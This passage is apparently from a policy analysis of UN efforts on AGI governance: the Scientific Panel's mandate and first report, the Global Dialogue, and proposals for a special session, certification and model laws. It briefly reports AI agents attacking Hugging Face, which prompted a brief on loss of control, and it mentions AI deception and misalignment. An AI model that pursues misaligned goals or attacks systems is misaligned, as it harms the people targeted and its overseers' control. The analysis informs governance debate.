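The certification proposal would require certifiers to verify that an AGI is aligned with human values, according to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides that Glenn prepared for the Council. Delphi participants had already raised the problem of proving alignment, and an international certifier would have no better method for doing so than a national one.

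Some of the ideas came from outside the study. Glenn's panel cites a 2024 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, for the framework convention. It also cites the red lines from the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Two of the panel's members, Bengio and Russell, had helped to start the dialogues and to reach those conclusions.

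### What the General Assembly created

On 26 August 2025, three months after Glenn's panel submitted its report, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Digital Compact had already provided for the scientific panel, and Glenn's panel mentions it as forthcoming, so its creation does not show that Glenn's panel succeeded. Glenn's panel had suggested that a session on AGI would fulfil the promise in the UN's 2024 Pact for the Future to start a global dialogue on AI governance, but the Assembly fulfilled it with a dialogue on AI in general.

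The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs on the non-military uses of AI. It can assess evidence but not recommend policies. Its work overlaps with what Glenn's panel wanted an observatory to do, but the Scientific Panel mainly reviews existing research, whereas the observatory would have tracked progress towards AGI as it happened.

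Member states had created the bodies by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Scientific Panel's 40 members. It called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote.

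The rule against recommendations became an issue on 1 July, when the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the Scientific Panel's first report. A reporter asked why the report did not propose an international body to examine new models before release. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Scientific Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. A year earlier he had put his name to recommendations on Glenn's panel, which had a different job, so he was not avoiding them on principle.

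### The dispute over AGI in the Scientific Panel

In Glenn's slides from May 2026, Bengio describes how the Scientific Panel was dealing with AGI. One working group was looking at misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and related safety issues, but "unfortunately" there was none on AGI. Bengio found the members much more worried about current harms, concentrated power, inequality, human rights, the environment and the Global South, which he agreed also mattered. Both members with ties to industry and ordinary academics resisted subjects that seemed more hypothetical. He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems, but not that it could plausibly lead to a loss of control.

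This is one side of a disagreement, relayed by Glenn, who was hoping for an AGI working group. The slides quote none of the members who resisted, but the Scientific Panel's task and its first report suggest several good reasons for their position.

Their job is to assess existing research, and there is little direct evidence about a system that nobody has built. If a scientific body makes claims it can't support, governments have a reason to ignore the rest of its work, and this one already had a powerful critic in the United States. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, so a chapter on AGI would have left less time for everything else.

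Current harms are also much better documented. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs, and sexual deepfakes that mainly harm women and children. It reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, and that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers. A member from a country that can neither build nor inspect such systems may well find this dependence more urgent than a superintelligence. Members with industry ties may have had a motive to play down the dangers of future models, but that would not explain why academics agreed with them.

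The best reply is in the same report, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. If an AGI could escape human control permanently, waiting for proof would be a serious mistake. The members also describe their mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, so they could have reported their disagreement about AGI without endorsing any forecast. Publishing an anonymous vote by the 40 members on how likely a loss of control is, along with their reasons, would have fitted that mandate well.

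Ressa instead explained how the drafting worked. When 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, she said, they "build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum that all the members agreed on. The printed report claims only broad agreement, with no member having to endorse every point. Either way, a danger that worries ten members a great deal and 30 only slightly may get less space than one that moderately worries all 40.

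Even so, the report went further than Bengio had feared. Its summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The introduction mentions AGI and superintelligence only in passing, as things people sometimes mean by "AI".

Loss of control became the subject of the first thematic brief after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief, which defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue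 it, and an environment that allowed it. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty about whether one will happen as reassuring.

The attack probably made it much easier to include the subject, because members who wanted evidence now had some. The brief also examines how the same mechanisms could create more serious risks in more capable agents. It brings Glenn's concerns about control to the UN, though as a question about AI agents rather than AGI.

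The press again confused the Scientific Panel with the UN. Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reported that the panel wants activity logs and kill switches, under a heading about what "the UN" wants to change. The panel describes that part of the brief as a review of practices in other high-risk sectors. The panel's findings don't need the UN's approval, and its July report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the UN's views.

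### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 participants came from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. *Dialogue as Governance* calls the meeting the first universal forum on AI governance with a mandate from the General Assembly.

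IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. This is discouraging for the Millennium Project's purposes, because only governments can request a special session or sign a treaty.

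The states were also divided about values. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their joint statement. EJIL: Talk! found many calls for coordination, but very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a threat to peace or security. It considered universal access to AI the only common theme that could lead to commitments.

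Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance, and mentions no treaty, agency or binding commitment. Few people would oppose such a system, but the call is too general to tell governments what to do. Two days of talks among so many participants could perhaps not have produced more. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will use the Panel's next annual report as its evidence.

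That week in Geneva, the UN also launched a commission of more than 40 leaders, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026), Stokel-Walker describes the commission's mandate as practical rather than regulatory. Its main tasks are to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, so it won't fill the gap that Glenn's panel identified either.

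### Prospects for a special session

Any member state can ask the Secretary-General for a special session of the General Assembly. The session takes place if a majority of members (97 states) agree within 30 days, and no state has a veto. In May 2026, Glenn's slides still listed a request by member states under "For Discussion". There is no public sign that any state has made one since.

The vote on the Scientific Panel shows that well over 97 states will support UN work on AI against American objections. But appointing experts commits a government to very little. To support a special session on AGI, governments would have to accept that AGI deserves more attention than access to AI, which many of them want. Governments can also object to a session on the grounds that the UN already has a Dialogue.

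The term "AGI" is another difficulty. In the slides, Glenn divides AGI into three stages. "Early AGI" only has to equal or exceed human intelligence across diverse cognitive tasks, and he notes that some people think it already exists. The 2023 study required any AGI to be able to edit its own code, but in the slides that ability arrives only in the middle stage, which Glenn thinks could come in two to five years. Diplomats at a special session would first have to decide which stage they were discussing. A session on keeping highly autonomous AI under human control would avoid that argument.

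AI safety reached the top of the UN's agenda in September 2026 without a special session. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Two days earlier, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute.

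At the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. This is fairly close to what Glenn's panel wanted from certification and an agency, though Guterres did not limit it to AGI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told the same Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The other members could outvote the United States and create an agency anyway. But American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so if the United States refused to admit the agency, it would have no access to many of the systems it was meant to oversee.

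### Routes around the Assembly

Glenn's slides contain several ideas that need fewer governments. One is a draft UN resolution for a "Committee of the Willing", which would do the feasibility study for an agency and let states that don't want the study stay out. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, supported the same general approach in Geneva. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports her saying that groups of countries need not wait until all 193 members agree on a framework. José Villalobos, another member of Glenn's panel, is leading work at the Future of Life Institute on a draft treaty covering both AI and AGI, which would give governments a text to negotiate.

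Glenn also asks whether the Club of Rome, an international group best known for its 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, should send more letters; it has evidently sent at least one. A letter from a famous organisation may persuade a minister to meet the experts, but it gives the minister no new evidence.

His last proposal is a draft resolution for the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the international organisation of national parliaments. It would have the IPU form a committee with AGI experts to write a model law for licensing the development and use of AGI. Any parliament could then adapt and pass it without waiting for a treaty. This would save small countries a lot of work, and countries with similar laws could more easily recognise each other's licences. But the IPU cannot make a parliament adopt anything, and the US Congress is not a member. The model law would bind most of the leading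 American developers at home only if Congress or a state legislature adopted it.
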